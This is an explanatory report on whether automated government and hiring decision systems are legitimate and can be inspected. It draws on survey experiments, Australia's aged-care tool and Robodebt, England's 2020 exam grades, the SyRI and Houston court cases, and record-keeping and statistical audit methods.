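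Acceptance means only that people put up with a system, whereas acceptability requires that they have good reason to accept its authority. A system's decisions are legally valid if the body making them has the legal power to do so and uses it as the law requires.

Legality, public acceptance and good reasons for acceptance can each exist without the others. Many Australians paid Robodebt demands that had no legal basis. An employer can satisfy New York's audit law with a tool that gives rejected applicants little reason to accept its results. A benefits agency could run a lawful, accurate and open fraud check that claimants still resent.

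Surveys usually measure acceptance as "perceived legitimacy". Waldman and Martin (2022), in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, quote two common definitions. For the sociologist Mark Suchman, legitimacy is a general perception that an organisation's actions are proper by a society's norms. For the psychologist Tom Tyler, it is a felt obligation to obey an authority regardless of personal gain. Both describe what people believe. Waldman and Martin also cite the political philosopher James Bohman, who holds that democratic decisions should be ones that everyone could accept, or that nobody could reasonably reject. A survey cannot apply Bohman's test, since a claimant may be content with a decision only because she does not know that the software counted her wages twice.

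### What changes people's ratings

In *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, Martin and Waldman (2022) ran nine online surveys about decisions by companies, each with 384 to 538 Americans. Each participant read 20 to 30 short descriptions and moved a slider to show how far they agreed that the decision was legitimate, on a hidden scale from −100 to +100. For example, a participant might read that a grocery store used a program to choose whom to hire, that the store turned the applicant down, that the program had partly relied on race, and that an outside firm checked the system for bias every year.

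The outcome affected ratings far more than the safeguards did. In the survey that varied only the type of decision and its outcome, a bad result lowered ratings by 44 points. In the survey that added safeguards, an appeal to a review board raised ratings by 8 points compared with only a notice that a program had made the decision, and a yearly independent audit raised them by 3. When the descriptions left out the outcome, the audit lowered ratings by 3 points. In one survey, using race rather than online activity lowered ratings by 47 points. Even with a good outcome and a right of appeal, decisions that relied partly on race averaged about −25.

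An appeal helped most after a bad outcome. These decisions were rated −4 on average when the description mentioned no safeguard and +18 when it mentioned an appeal. The averages come from separate surveys, so differences in respondents or wording could explain part of the gap.

These ratings are weak evidence of whether a decision policy deserves support. The same policy gives some people good results and others bad ones, so a rating that moves by 44 points with the result mostly reflects whether the result was good. Martin and Waldman say that they measured perceptions and are not defending the use of such software.

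Waldman and Martin's survey on government decisions covered five matters, from repairing potholes to granting parole. They told 294 people that a computer program had made the decisions and 305 that officials had. Each ten-percentage-point increase in the error rate lowered the software's rating by 11 points and the officials' by 15. Hiring a professional to oversee the software raised its rating by 11 points compared with notice alone. Adding an overseer therefore raised the rating about as much as cutting the error rate by ten percentage points, although participants were never told that the overseer caught any errors.

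Other experiments also find that people prefer human involvement. *Fair governance with humans and machines* compared four arrangements, from full human discretion to full automation. Participants rated machine predictions with high human involvement as the fairest and full automation as the least fair. In *Legit or Not?*, a small student experiment on Dutch local government, Sanchez Velez (2025) found that the 164 participants considered automated decisions less legitimate when nobody oversaw them.

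*Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) compared two forms of openness, giving people access to an algorithm and explaining its decision, in scenarios about a refused visa and suspected welfare fraud. Explaining the decision had a larger effect on trust, and some of that trust extended to the official involved, but the effects differed between the two scenarios. According to the paper's page in FORRT's catalogue of replications, a 2025 replication by Fang and colleagues confirmed that explanations help but found that access matters too.

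The most detailed recent evidence comes from people whom such systems judge. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to make eight choices, each between two imaginary hiring systems. The researchers varied the systems' features randomly and independently, so they could estimate how much each feature changed the chance that an applicant would choose a system.

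| Change to the hiring system | Effect on the chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A person decides after AI suggestions, instead of AI alone | +28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections of qualified applicants fall from 30% to 10% | +28.5 |
| AI screens first and a person then decides, instead of AI alone | +25.7 |
| A person reviews the case again after a rejection | +15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | +12.9 |
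| The system gives a meaningful explanation | +12.8 |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | +6.8 |

Applicants gave an audit less weight than any other feature. Wang and colleagues had predicted this because an audit concerns differences between groups and doesn't give individuals a way to challenge a rejection.

On five-point scales, the job seekers also rated the legitimacy of AI hiring in general at 2.85 on average and their intention to apply to employers that use it at 3.24. About 8 per cent doubted that it was legitimate but intended to apply anyway. So an employer cannot conclude from a large number of applications that applicants approve of its methods.

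### Reassurance about poor systems

Wang and colleagues found that an appeal, a human alternative and a bias audit each made a system more acceptable by about the same amount whether it wrongly rejected 10 or 30 per cent of qualified applicants. The differences were smaller than five percentage points, the limit the researchers had set beforehand for a negligible change. This suggests that applicants value an appeal for more than reversing mistakes, since otherwise they should value it more when mistakes are common.

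Assurance can therefore make people more willing to accept even a poor system. The applicants in this experiment could see the error rate, but real applicants seldom know it, so they have less reason to discount a reassuring label.

Several explanations are possible, and some are reasonable. Applicants may value an appeal because it treats them with respect, regardless of how many errors it corrects. They may also take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system works better than its stated error rate suggests. A bias audit offers no overall reduction in errors, so there is no strong reason for its value to rise with the error rate.

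Research on certificates gives more cause for concern, although the results conflict. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), which concerns automated investment advice, cites some studies in which labels had no effect on trust and others in which they increased it. According to one of them, labels raise trust only in systems below a certain level of trustworthiness. If that is right, certificates mainly benefit the less trustworthy systems.

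Explanations carry a similar risk, because an agency could gain trust with an explanation that would not help anyone find an error. An early summary of two experiments on police software, *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (2021), reports that telling people what else they could do had a "limited but real effect" on trust among 1,005 participants. The published version, *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2024), suggests that people may respond to the effort of explaining, regardless of what the explanation contains.

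These studies were all short, most used imaginary systems, and audits had only small effects. They are a reason not to treat public confidence as evidence that oversight works, but they do not show that people would keep supporting a bad system after it had harmed them.

### The aged-care tool that assessors could not override

On 1 November 2025, Australia introduced a new government-funded programme to help older people who live at home. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool. Software then sets the funding. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes the software as a rules-based algorithm, which means its designers wrote the rules rather than training it on past cases.

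The funding has eight levels, from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. According to the Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*, a result one level too low or too high can change a person's funding by A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year. The designers relied on experts' estimates of how much support people who gave particular answers would need. No public evidence shows that anyone had compared those estimates with the care people turned out to need.

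The government also removed the assessors' power to override the result, against expert advice. It wanted consistency across thousands of cases, because two assessors can judge the same person differently. Officials knew that the restriction needed explaining. The Department of Health and Aged Care's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) include an email of 14 October 2025 with the subject "Dot points on override", marked high importance. According to Aged Care Guide, a Senate hearing later established that the government had not trialled the algorithm before its launch or consulted care providers and consumer groups about the override.

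Complaints began within months. *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that on 9 February 2026 an independent member of parliament asked the minister whether the reforms were "robo aged care". About 800 people asked for a review of their assessment. Aged Care Guide gives the results of 541 requests: reviewers confirmed 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, people withdrew 215 requests, and another 102 had no legal standing. Reviewers therefore changed or set aside 59 per cent of the decisions they ruled on. Appeals are a skewed sample, so this figure is not the tool's error rate, and critics said the tool also overestimated some people's needs.

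In April the Commonwealth Ombudsman began to investigate. At first he examined the complaints and not the algorithm, according to HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026). The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) called for human oversight, transparency and accessible review.

In June the opposition introduced a bill to let assessors change the tool's result when, in their clinical judgment, it was wrong. According to HelloCare (2026), the bill would also require notices to explain how the tool was used and let anyone assessed since November 2025 ask for a new assessment. The Senate had voted for the override by 6 July, according to Aged Care Insite's *Integrated Assessment Tool*. Aged Care Insite later reported that the governing Labor Party had then moved to shut down debate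 on the bill, and that the bill had stalled.

In a severe report in October 2026, the Ombudsman found that many of the tool's results were inappropriate and that the department might still not understand key parts of the legal framework it had created. He made ten recommendations, including a change in the law to let assessors override mistakes. According to Orange City Life, he wrote that "a reasonable person would, in my view, lack confidence" in the system's fairness and consistency. This is a finding about acceptability because it concerns whether people have reason to trust the system, rather than how many are unhappy with it.

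Ministers replied that they had listened and acted, and would consider the report carefully. They pointed to an independent review of how assessments are carried out, due in the first half of 2027. By then the tool will have been setting people's funding for more than a year.

### England's exam grades

Public pressure worked much faster in England. The government cancelled school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. The exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to produce A-level grades, on which university places depend. Teachers had submitted a grade for each pupil, but Ofqual expected these grades to be generous and wanted results comparable with earlier years.

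For each subject, teachers also ranked their pupils from strongest to weakest. The algorithm took the grades that the school's pupils had achieved in that subject over the previous three years and adjusted them if the current pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams. It then assigned the adjusted grades to the current pupils in order of rank.

Suppose 20 pupils take history at a school where 10 per cent of past pupils got an A, 30 per cent a B, 40 per cent a C and 20 per cent a D. If no adjustment is needed, the top two pupils get an A, the next six a B, the next eight a C and the last four a D. The teacher's own grades have no effect in a class this large, so the pupils ranked third, fourth and fifth get a B even if the teacher thought they deserved an A.

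In classes of 15 or fewer, Ofqual gave some weight to the teachers' grades, and in classes of fewer than five it used only those grades. Small classes are more common in private schools, so their pupils benefited more often from generous teacher grades. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2 points at comprehensives.

Pupils received their results on 13 August. The algorithm had lowered about 39 per cent of the teachers' grades, and pupils protested outside the education ministry. On 17 August the government gave every pupil the higher of the teacher's grade and the algorithm's.

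This pressure was unusually effective because all the pupils received their results on the same day, many could compare them with their teachers' grades, and universities were about to fill their places. Rejected job applicants and benefit claimants rarely have any of these advantages.

The pupils also had a good argument, however many of them protested. Older pupils' results limited each pupil's grade, even if she had never met them, and she had little chance to show that she was better. Waldman and Martin link the protests to their finding that people object to decisions based on general data. The link is loose, because the general data in their survey came from people's online browsing.

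### Secret calculations in court

Courts ask whether a body had lawful authority for its decision. Two rulings show that secrecy can defeat that authority even if nobody proves that the software made a mistake.

SyRI was a Dutch system that combined government records on matters such as work, tax, benefits and housing to identify people who might be committing fraud. Agencies used it in poorer neighbourhoods. The state kept the risk model and its indicators secret, arguing that people could otherwise change their behaviour to avoid detection. Civil rights groups and a trade union sued.

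In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A state may interfere with private life to prevent fraud, but it must balance the two interests fairly. The court accepted that aim and did not forbid all software of this kind. It objected that neither the public nor the judges could check how the model worked, and that the state did not routinely tell people that the system had processed their data. Without that information, the court could not establish whether the state had done enough to prevent discrimination against people in poor areas, and this counted against the state because it had to justify the interference. *Beyond Explanation* (2026), which catalogues challenges to benefit systems, lists the case as a success for the claimants.

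In the Houston case, the city's school district used software from the company SAS to compare pupils' test results with predicted results and attribute the difference to their teachers. SAS treated the calculation as a trade secret. The district used the resulting scores when deciding on bonuses and dismissals, and a teachers' union sued.

The union relied on the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars states from taking a person's property without due process of law. A teacher's contractual right to keep a job counts as property. In May 2017 a federal judge let this claim go to trial because teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores and so could not contest mistakes. The district had refused to correct individual scores because recalculating one could change every other teacher's result.

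The judge rejected a separate claim that the scores were too inaccurate to use, because a public employer may use an imprecise measure for a rational purpose. SAS did not have to reveal its trade secret, because the remedy for an unfair procedure was to stop the district from relying on the scores. The case settled before trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of these scores as long as the teachers could not verify them.

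The two rulings rest on different rights, and the Houston judge did not finally decide the due process claim. But in both cases the public body had a weaker legal case because the people affected could not check its software, and the same could happen with an accurate system.

### Reasons to value responsiveness

One way responsiveness can make a system more acceptable is by correcting errors, because people know things about their own lives that the software does not record. Corrections matter more when they change the policy as well as the individual decision.

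People have more reason to accept a rule, even if they argued against it and lost, when they had a fair chance to object and those in charge had to answer the objection. A complaints line set up after launch is a weak substitute, particularly for people who cannot refuse the system. An 85-year-old who needs help washing, for example, cannot choose another government the way a job seeker can apply to another employer. Wang and colleagues leave open whether their results would hold where people have no alternative.

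The third reason is that a public body has no right to impose a decision that the law does not allow, however popular or accurate the decision is. Obeying court rulings is therefore necessary for a system to be acceptable, but it is not enough, because an agency can correctly apply an unjust law.

### Objections and replies

Public pressure favours people who can organise. In April 2026, MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) demanded an inquiry into the tool itself on behalf of people with motor neurone disease. In June, people with the disease gained priority access to aged-care services. There is no evidence that the campaign caused the change, and the disease's rapid progression is a good medical reason for priority. But people with an equally urgent condition may have to wait if they have no national charity to campaign for them.

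Responding to public pressure should mean answering the reason someone gives and then applying that answer to everyone it covers. If a patient's rapid decline justifies priority, the rule should cover every illness that progresses as fast. Courts and ombudsmen can help, because one claimant with a good argument can obtain a change that thousands of others need. They cannot remove the bias completely, because somebody still has to bring the case or complain.

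Pressure may also remove a system that works better than its replacement. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a field experiment in which child-protection staff decided which reports to investigate. Staff who used an algorithm produced smaller disparities between groups than staff without one did, or than the algorithm alone would have. If a campaign against biased software had ended its use there, the disparities might have grown. *Beyond Explanation* records Oregon's decision to discontinue a child-welfare system in 2022 as a success, but ending a system does not show whether later decisions were fairer.

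England's reversal also caused problems. The share of A and A* grades rose from about 28 to 38 per cent, and universities had to find room for more students than they had planned for. Pupils whose teachers graded strictly gained less than those whose teachers graded generously.

Accuracy alone does not resolve the complaints of the pupils or the Houston teachers, because a person can reasonably demand a way to challenge a mistake in her own case. Accuracy is still a strong argument against removing a system hastily. An agency can often repair the software, publish its rules or add an appeal while it compares the system's results with those of the alternative. If a system has no legal basis, the agency has to stop using it but can still measure whether the replacement does better.

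Changes to a system may also be symbolic, reassuring people without altering the decisions made about them. The survey experiments make this plausible, since human involvement, appeals and audits raised acceptance without any proof that they worked. An override for aged-care assessors could be largely symbolic if they are too busy to question the software, or if they defer to it, as Green expects of human overseers. Later legislation can also weaken the effect of a court victory. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a broader law on sharing data between agencies, which critics called "Super SyRI".

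Defenders of responsiveness can reply that even a symbolic concession helps critics later, because a minister who promises human judgment has to explain why assessors never exercise it. The strength of this reply depends on how much information those critics have. To show that a change is real, the Australian government would have to say how often assessors depart from the tool, in which direction and why, and whether it has reopened the decisions of people who received too little.

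## The records a system must keep to be inspected later

In November 2019 the Australian government stopped raising Robodebt demands from averaged income alone. Its benefits agency, Services Australia, then needed a list of the debts that relied on averaging, but its records had no marker for how it had calculated each debt. In *Services Australia's Income Compliance Program*, Manthorpe (2021), then Commonwealth Ombudsman, describes the search that followed.

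Staff had to look for signs of averaging. The software spread a year's income evenly across every fortnight, so staff began with debts where at least 90 per cent of the fortnightly earnings were identical. This test was imperfect because a person on a fixed salary also earns the same every fortnight. In February 2020 the agency added debts that its first search had left out, and more than 97,000 of these relied on averaging.

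By August 2020 the agency had counted 525,648 averaged debts, about 70 per cent of the debts the programme had raised. It thought it might have missed another 2,000 to 6,000, and by October it had found 113 of them. KPMG, the accounting firm the agency hired to check the search, called the method reasonable given the limits of the data, but noted that the agency had accepted a high risk of missing some debts.

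Staff repeated the original mistake during the search. They recorded whether they thought a debt relied on averaging, but did not have to record their evidence. If anyone had disputed the result, the next reviewer would have had to start again.

Some records were ambiguous as well as incomplete. Staff put debts in a separate category if the person had "agreed" that the averaged income was right. Manthorpe objected that people might have confirmed the annual total without understanding that the software would spread it across fortnights. To settle this, the agency would have needed to store the exact question each person answered.

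Manthorpe concluded that the agency should have recorded the basis of each debt, including any payslips or other evidence it relied on. Even a one-character code for the method would have helped, and the codes for all of the programme's roughly 750,000 debts would have filled less than one megabyte.

### Records from purchase to audit

Before anything goes wrong, an agency can decide which records to keep. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* proposes a framework for this, based on English administrative law. Courts that review an official's decision under that law mostly examine how the official reached it, and seldom ask whether they would have decided the same way. For example, an official must consider relevant information and ignore irrelevant information. A court can apply this test to software by examining which inputs the designers chose and what data staff entered, often without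 needing to understand the model's internal calculations.

The framework divides a system's life into four stages. In the first, commissioning, managers decide what the system is for and buy it. They should record their reasons and keep the contract and any assessment of the system's likely effects. The contract matters because the vendor may hold much of the evidence. The paper mentions an Australian who could not find out how software had calculated a rent subsidy, because another company owned the software and claimed intellectual property rights.

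While building a model, developers should record where the data came from, how they changed it, which methods they rejected and how the model performed in tests. They should also record which measurable quantities they used as stand-ins for what they cared about. A note that a health score used future cost to represent medical need would have pointed reviewers towards the fault that Obermeyer's team later found.

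The choice of fairness measure also belongs in the record. Cobbe, Lee and Singh give the example of an American tool that predicts reoffending. Critics found that, among defendants who committed no further crime, the tool had rated Black defendants as medium or high risk more than twice as often as white defendants. Its developers replied that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. In practice a tool cannot meet both standards at once, so a reviewer needs to know which one the developers chose and why.

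The third stage, decision-making, covers staff training, the inputs and outputs of each case, what the software displayed to staff, and what happened to the person afterwards. Cobbe, Lee and Singh stress that these records must describe what people actually did, since daily practice often departs from the manual. Someone who read only the invented benefits agency's manual would not have learned that one district office was investigating claims that scored below the cut-off.

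In the last stage, investigation, the agency keeps a log of the findings of each audit, the repairs that followed, and who has seen the records. A later auditor can then check whether anyone acted on the previous report.

Cobbe, Lee and Singh want agencies to store information selectively. It should be accurate, relevant to the people who will judge the system, proportionate to their needs, and presented so that they can understand it. The paper is a guide to where records may be needed, and it leaves the details to each field. It reports no trial of the framework, so it does not show that agencies which follow the framework get better audits.

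### Data that crosses between organisations

A wrong figure may enter the data long before the data reaches the agency that makes the decision. In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) propose tracking the whole chain of data that leads to a decision, and the later actions that depend on that decision. They call this decision provenance. In computing, provenance means information about where data came from and what happened to it on the way.

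Robodebt lacked this information at a crucial point, when it converted a single annual total from the tax office into fortnightly amounts in a person's benefit record. If each amount had carried the label "calculated from annual total", staff could have found the affected debts with a simple search.

Provenance also helps after an agency corrects a mistake. Suppose the agency tells a housing association that it has suspended a household's payment, and the association starts eviction proceedings. If a tribunal restores the payment, the agency needs to know who received the earlier message so it can send a correction. Singh and colleagues point out that organisations usually lose sight of data once they pass it to someone else. A complete provenance record therefore requires every organisation to keep its part and share it when necessary.

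### The record of one suspended payment

The record below is for a housing support claim at the invented agency. The software suspended the payment in July, after the manager had lowered the cut-off from 80, the announced figure, to 75.

| Field | Entry | Question an auditor can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and sources | Wages of $1,240 from the employer; wages of $1,240 from the tax office; total used, $2,480 | Were the facts right, and where did any error enter? |
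| Policy version | April model, June rules, benefits law as amended in January | Which policy and which law applied that day? |
| Output | Score of 78 | Does the stored model produce the same score again? |
| Threshold | 75; the fraud manager changed it from 80 on 3 June | Did the score justify an investigation, and had the agency announced the rule? |
| Human action | On 14 July an investigator opened the file for 40 seconds and left the suspension in place | Did anybody examine the case? |
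| Reason | "Undeclared wages of $1,240" | What did the investigator rely on? |
| Notice | Letter of 15 July with both wage entries and appeal instructions | Could the household have spotted and challenged the error? |
| Appeal | Tribunal restored payment on 20 September because of double-counted wages | Did the agency correct the error, and could it affect other claims? |

The error is in the first row, where the employer and the tax office reported the same wages and the software added them together. An auditor who sees this in one household's appeal can search for every claim where the two sources gave identical amounts and the software used the sum. That search would find the other 400 files with the same error. If the agency had stored only the total of $2,480, nobody could run the search.

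The software correctly applied the manager's new rule, which the agency had never announced. Without the threshold in the record, an auditor who knew only the announced cut-off of 80 would blame the investigation on a staff error. The version label has limited value unless the agency or vendor keeps a working copy of the model, because an auditor cannot re-run a deleted model.

Without a record of how long each review took, auditors could not distinguish a careful review from one where the investigator only clicked through. If most reviews took 40 seconds, auditors would have reason to doubt that investigators were checking the software, although a single review that short may have been an easy case. Investigators should record the reason for each decision when they make it, not after a complaint.

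If the agency did not keep its notices, auditors could not tell whether a low number of appeals meant that the software made few mistakes or that the letters did not explain how to appeal. The agency also needs records of the 38,000 claims it did not investigate, so that auditors can compare investigation rates between groups and look for fraud the software missed.

### A random share of cases decided by hand

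Even complete records cannot show what staff would have decided without the software. Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, propose that agencies find out by having staff decide a random share of cases unaided. They call this prospective benchmarking.

The US Social Security Administration has software called Insight that flags possible errors in draft decisions on disability benefits. The agency could switch it off for randomly chosen cases and compare their results with those of the other cases. Random choice matters because offices that volunteer for new software may also have better managers. The agency once compared offices that had adopted a tool for grouping similar cases to offices that had refused it. Engstrom and Ho argue that this comparison could not separate the tool's effect from that of a more committed manager.

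Suppose the invented benefits agency hides the fraud scores for 2,000 of its 40,000 claims. Staff choose 100 of these to investigate and find fraud in 12. Among the other 38,000 claims, the software selects 1,900 and investigators find fraud in 285, or 15 per cent. The software's rate is slightly higher than the staff's 12 per cent, but with only 100 investigations the staff's true rate could easily be anywhere from 7 to 20 per cent. Engstrom and Ho do not specify how many cases an agency should hold back. In this example, 2,000 would be too few to tell which method is better at choosing cases.

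That comparison would also miss any fraud that neither the staff nor the software suspected. To estimate it, the agency could fully investigate 1,000 randomly chosen claims while continuing to pay the households. If it found 20 frauds, there would be about 800 among all 40,000 claims, although the true number could plausibly be between 500 and 1,200. If the software had found 300 of those 800, it would have missed about 500.

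If benchmarking continues after launch, it can show that a model has become less accurate as claimants or their circumstances change. Benchmarking also lets an agency hold a vendor to a standard without seeing the vendor's code, and it keeps some staff in practice at deciding cases themselves.

The comparison can still mislead. Staff who have worked with the software for years may look only for the problems it usually flags, so Engstrom and Ho suggest including people with long experience from before it was introduced. Reviewers who fear losing their jobs may work unusually hard to beat the software, while those who like it may copy what they expect it to do. Reviewing cases in teams could reduce both problems. Staff must also see the original documents, because they could make the same mistake as the software if they saw only the total of $2,480.

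If the software is better than the staff, people in the manual group will receive worse decisions. Engstrom and Ho reply that an agency usually does not know whether its software is better until it has made the comparison. This argument is stronger when the system is new than when it has already passed several such tests.

Agencies have little reason to look for failures in their own software. Engstrom and Ho describe how Sunnyvale, a California city, became famous in the 1990s for measuring the performance of its services. When its overall score fell, the city reweighted the measures, and when that did not help, it stopped using the score. An agency could do the same with a benchmark unless someone else sets the measures beforehand. Engstrom and Ho suggest that Congress could require benchmarking, or that courts could reject decisions made with untested software. They do not report a trial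 of benchmarking.

### Public registers

People can't ask for a system's records if they don't know the system exists. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner searched the websites of 23 federal agencies that the law allows to automate decisions. Its *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* reports that four agencies disclosed that they did so, nine mentioned automated decisions without confirming that they made any, and ten did not mention them. None had published a policy on automated decisions.

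The other 19 agencies may have had the power to automate decisions without using it, so they were not necessarily hiding anything. The OAIC did not ask them whether they used it, but it found outside evidence that two of them probably did. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* describes a regulator that said it did not use AI without human oversight, although its online portal calculated fees automatically. The regulator's statement could still be true if it did not count a fee calculator as AI. The OAIC therefore recommends that agencies disclose every kind of automation they use for decisions, including simple calculators, and list the decisions involved.

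From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy law is also due to require many organisations to disclose in their privacy policies when a program makes or substantially shapes decisions that significantly affect people, according to the legal news site Mondaq. This will help people find out that such systems exist, but it will be less useful to auditors because organisations will not have to record in the policy which version of a model was in use on a particular day.

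A good register would list each system with its purpose, legal basis, owner and dates of use, and would keep entries for retired systems. Auditors could then draw a random sample from it. But they would also need to compare the register with purchase records and software inventories, because an agency could keep its worst system out of the sample by not registering it.

### Legal duties to keep logs

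The EU AI Act requires some record-keeping for high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring and public benefits. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers, the act's term for developers, to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. Article 26 gives deployers the same duty. Other laws can set a different period.

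Deployers must also monitor the system while they use it. Article 72 requires providers to keep collecting and analysing information about its performance after they have sold it.

These duties were due to apply to uses such as hiring and benefits from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect six days earlier and postponed them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products that already have their own EU safety rules.

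Six months is short compared with how long faults can go unnoticed. Australia's unlawful benefit cancellations began in April 2022, and lawyers noticed the problem about 17 months later. An agency that deleted its logs after six months would have lost the first 11 months of evidence by then. Since October 2025, California's civil rights regulations have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for at least four years.

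A log of technical events kept under the European act may not include the investigator's reason or the letter to the household. The act also does not cover software that only follows rules written entirely by people, so it probably would not cover a formula like Robodebt's averaging.

### Privacy, cost and trade secrets

A detailed decision record can itself harm the person it describes. It may combine wages, family circumstances and suspicions of fraud in one file, which a thief could steal or the police could request. Auditors checking for discrimination may also need to know where the person was born. European data protection law generally forbids organisations to keep personal data longer than they need it. *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*, an article on the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen, treats the act's six-month retention period as a baseline for deciding when to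 delete logs.

An agency can reduce this conflict by keeping different records for different periods. It could store old models, thresholds and approvals for many years, since most of these contain little personal information. It could keep every person's full file until the time for appeals and legal claims has passed, and then keep only a random sample with the names removed. Auditors could still use the sample to find an old fault, but the agency could no longer identify everyone it owed money. Where a mistaken decision can create a large debt, the agency has a strong reason to keep the full files longer.

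Storage cost is a weak reason not to keep basic decision records. If each of the invented agency's records took 20 kilobytes, a year's records would take 800 megabytes and fit on a cheap memory stick. Recording every internal operation of a large system can take far more space, and reviewers may struggle to find anything useful in those records. Staff time spent organising records and answering questions about them usually costs more than storage.

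An agency can protect a vendor's legitimate secrets by letting auditors inspect the records under a duty of confidentiality instead of publishing them. It can still give each claimant the facts, the rule and the reason behind the decision in her case. It should secure the right to do both in the purchase contract, because it has less bargaining power after it buys the software.

### Records written to please auditors

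People who know that auditors will read a record may write what the auditors want to see. An investigator could paste the same approved sentence into every file, or leave a case open on the screen to make the review look longer. A company could bury an embarrassing fact in thousands of pages, which Cobbe, Lee and Singh call strategic opacity. They warn that a well-meaning organisation can create the same problem by disclosing too much.

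Auditors can look for patterns that honest work rarely produces, like the pollution readings in Gujarat that clustered just below the legal limit. If 900 of 1,000 files contain the same reason in the same words, auditors can probably learn little from it about how anyone decided. They can also compare written reasons with automatic logs of which documents the investigator opened, and interview staff about a random sample of cases.

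Tidy paperwork still has some value as evidence. In the Indonesian villages Olken studied, better paperwork scores were associated with less missing money. But none of these checks reliably detects someone who carefully rewrites the logs before the auditors arrive. To detect that, an agency needs tamper-evident logs, in which any later change leaves a trace.

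## Checking decisions with statistics and cryptographic proofs

An auditor who cannot see an agency's records can still count outcomes. If a hiring tool favours men, the selection rates for men and women will differ in the long run. In a single year, however, chance can hide a bias or make an unbiased tool look biased, so the count is more reliable when more people have applied.

### How many cases an audit needs

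Auditors commonly accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is no gap, and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of the size that concerns them. If two groups are equally large and their true selection rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power, and the square of their sum is 7.84. To tell selection rates of 50 and 40 per cent apart, an auditor needs 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 385 people per group. To tell 5 and 4 per cent apart, the auditor needs about 6,700 per group, although the impact ratio is 0.8 in both cases.

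An employer that picks one applicant in twenty may never have enough applicants for a reliable test. With 500 men and 500 women, an auditor would detect a gap between selection rates of 5 and 4 per cent only about one time in eight, so a finding of "no significant difference" would be weak evidence that the two rates are equal. Gaps are even harder to detect when one group is small. If half of all applicants belong to the comparison group and 2 per cent to the group that may be at a disadvantage, an employer needs nearly 10,000 applicants before an auditor can reliably detect even a gap between 50 and 40 per cent. Testing many groups at once makes false alarms more likely, as with the many ratios in New York's hiring audits.

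Somebody therefore has to decide what happens when the data are inconclusive, which *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats as a question about the burden of proof. Suppose an employer selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women. The impact ratio is 0.84, but with so few applicants the true ratio could plausibly be from 0.62 to 1.14. The employer passes if the auditor presumes that the tool meets the four-fifths rule and fails if the auditor presumes that it breaks the rule, because the data refute neither presumption. With the same selection rates, the employer would need roughly 2,700 applicants of each sex to refute the presumption that the tool breaks the rule.

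A presumption of compliance gives employers a reason to hand over as little data as possible. New York City's rules call for enough data to make a bias audit "statistically significant", but Cen and Alur point out that the rules do not specify which presumption the auditor should test. A significant result can overturn a presumption but never confirm it. If a tool is fair and the auditor presumes it is, more data will not make the audit significant.

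### What each kind of access allows

Past outcomes do not show how a tool would treat someone unlike past applicants, or why it makes the decisions it does. To find out, an auditor needs access to the tool or to the materials its developers used. Cen and Alur compare several kinds of access.

| Access | What an auditor can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Missing groups, errors, and where the data came from | How the finished model behaves, since the same data can produce very different models |
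| Training code and procedure | What developers told the model to maximise and how they tested it | How the finished model behaves |
| Model design without its learned values | Which inputs it uses and how its parts fit together | How the finished model behaves |
| Queries to the finished model (black-box access) | How it responds to any case the auditor invents | The developers' reasons and how to repair a fault |
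| The finished model with its learned values | Its responses and its internal calculations | The developers' reasons |

An auditor with access to the training procedure can spot a bad goal early. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking software began giving emoji reactions, including the angry face, five times the weight of a "like". In 2019, company staff found that posts which drew angry reactions were unusually likely to contain misinformation, and the public learned of this from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had seen the ranking formula in 2017 could have asked the company to justify it.

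Cen and Alur nevertheless conclude that black-box access is the minimum, because an auditor cannot tell from the data, code and design how a particular model behaves. Queries also partly solve the sample-size problem. An auditor can submit 1,000 applications twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. If the tool always gives the same application the same score, any difference in score must come from the name. But invented applications may not resemble real ones, and a tool that ignores names can still put women at a disadvantage by penalising career breaks.

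By contrast, *Accountable Algorithms* ranks black-box testing as the least powerful way to examine software, because a tester who can read the code knows where to look for faults. Both views can be right, since an auditor who can only submit queries may find that a tool penalises career breaks without learning whether the developers intended it or which part of the model to change.

### The audited model and the deployed model

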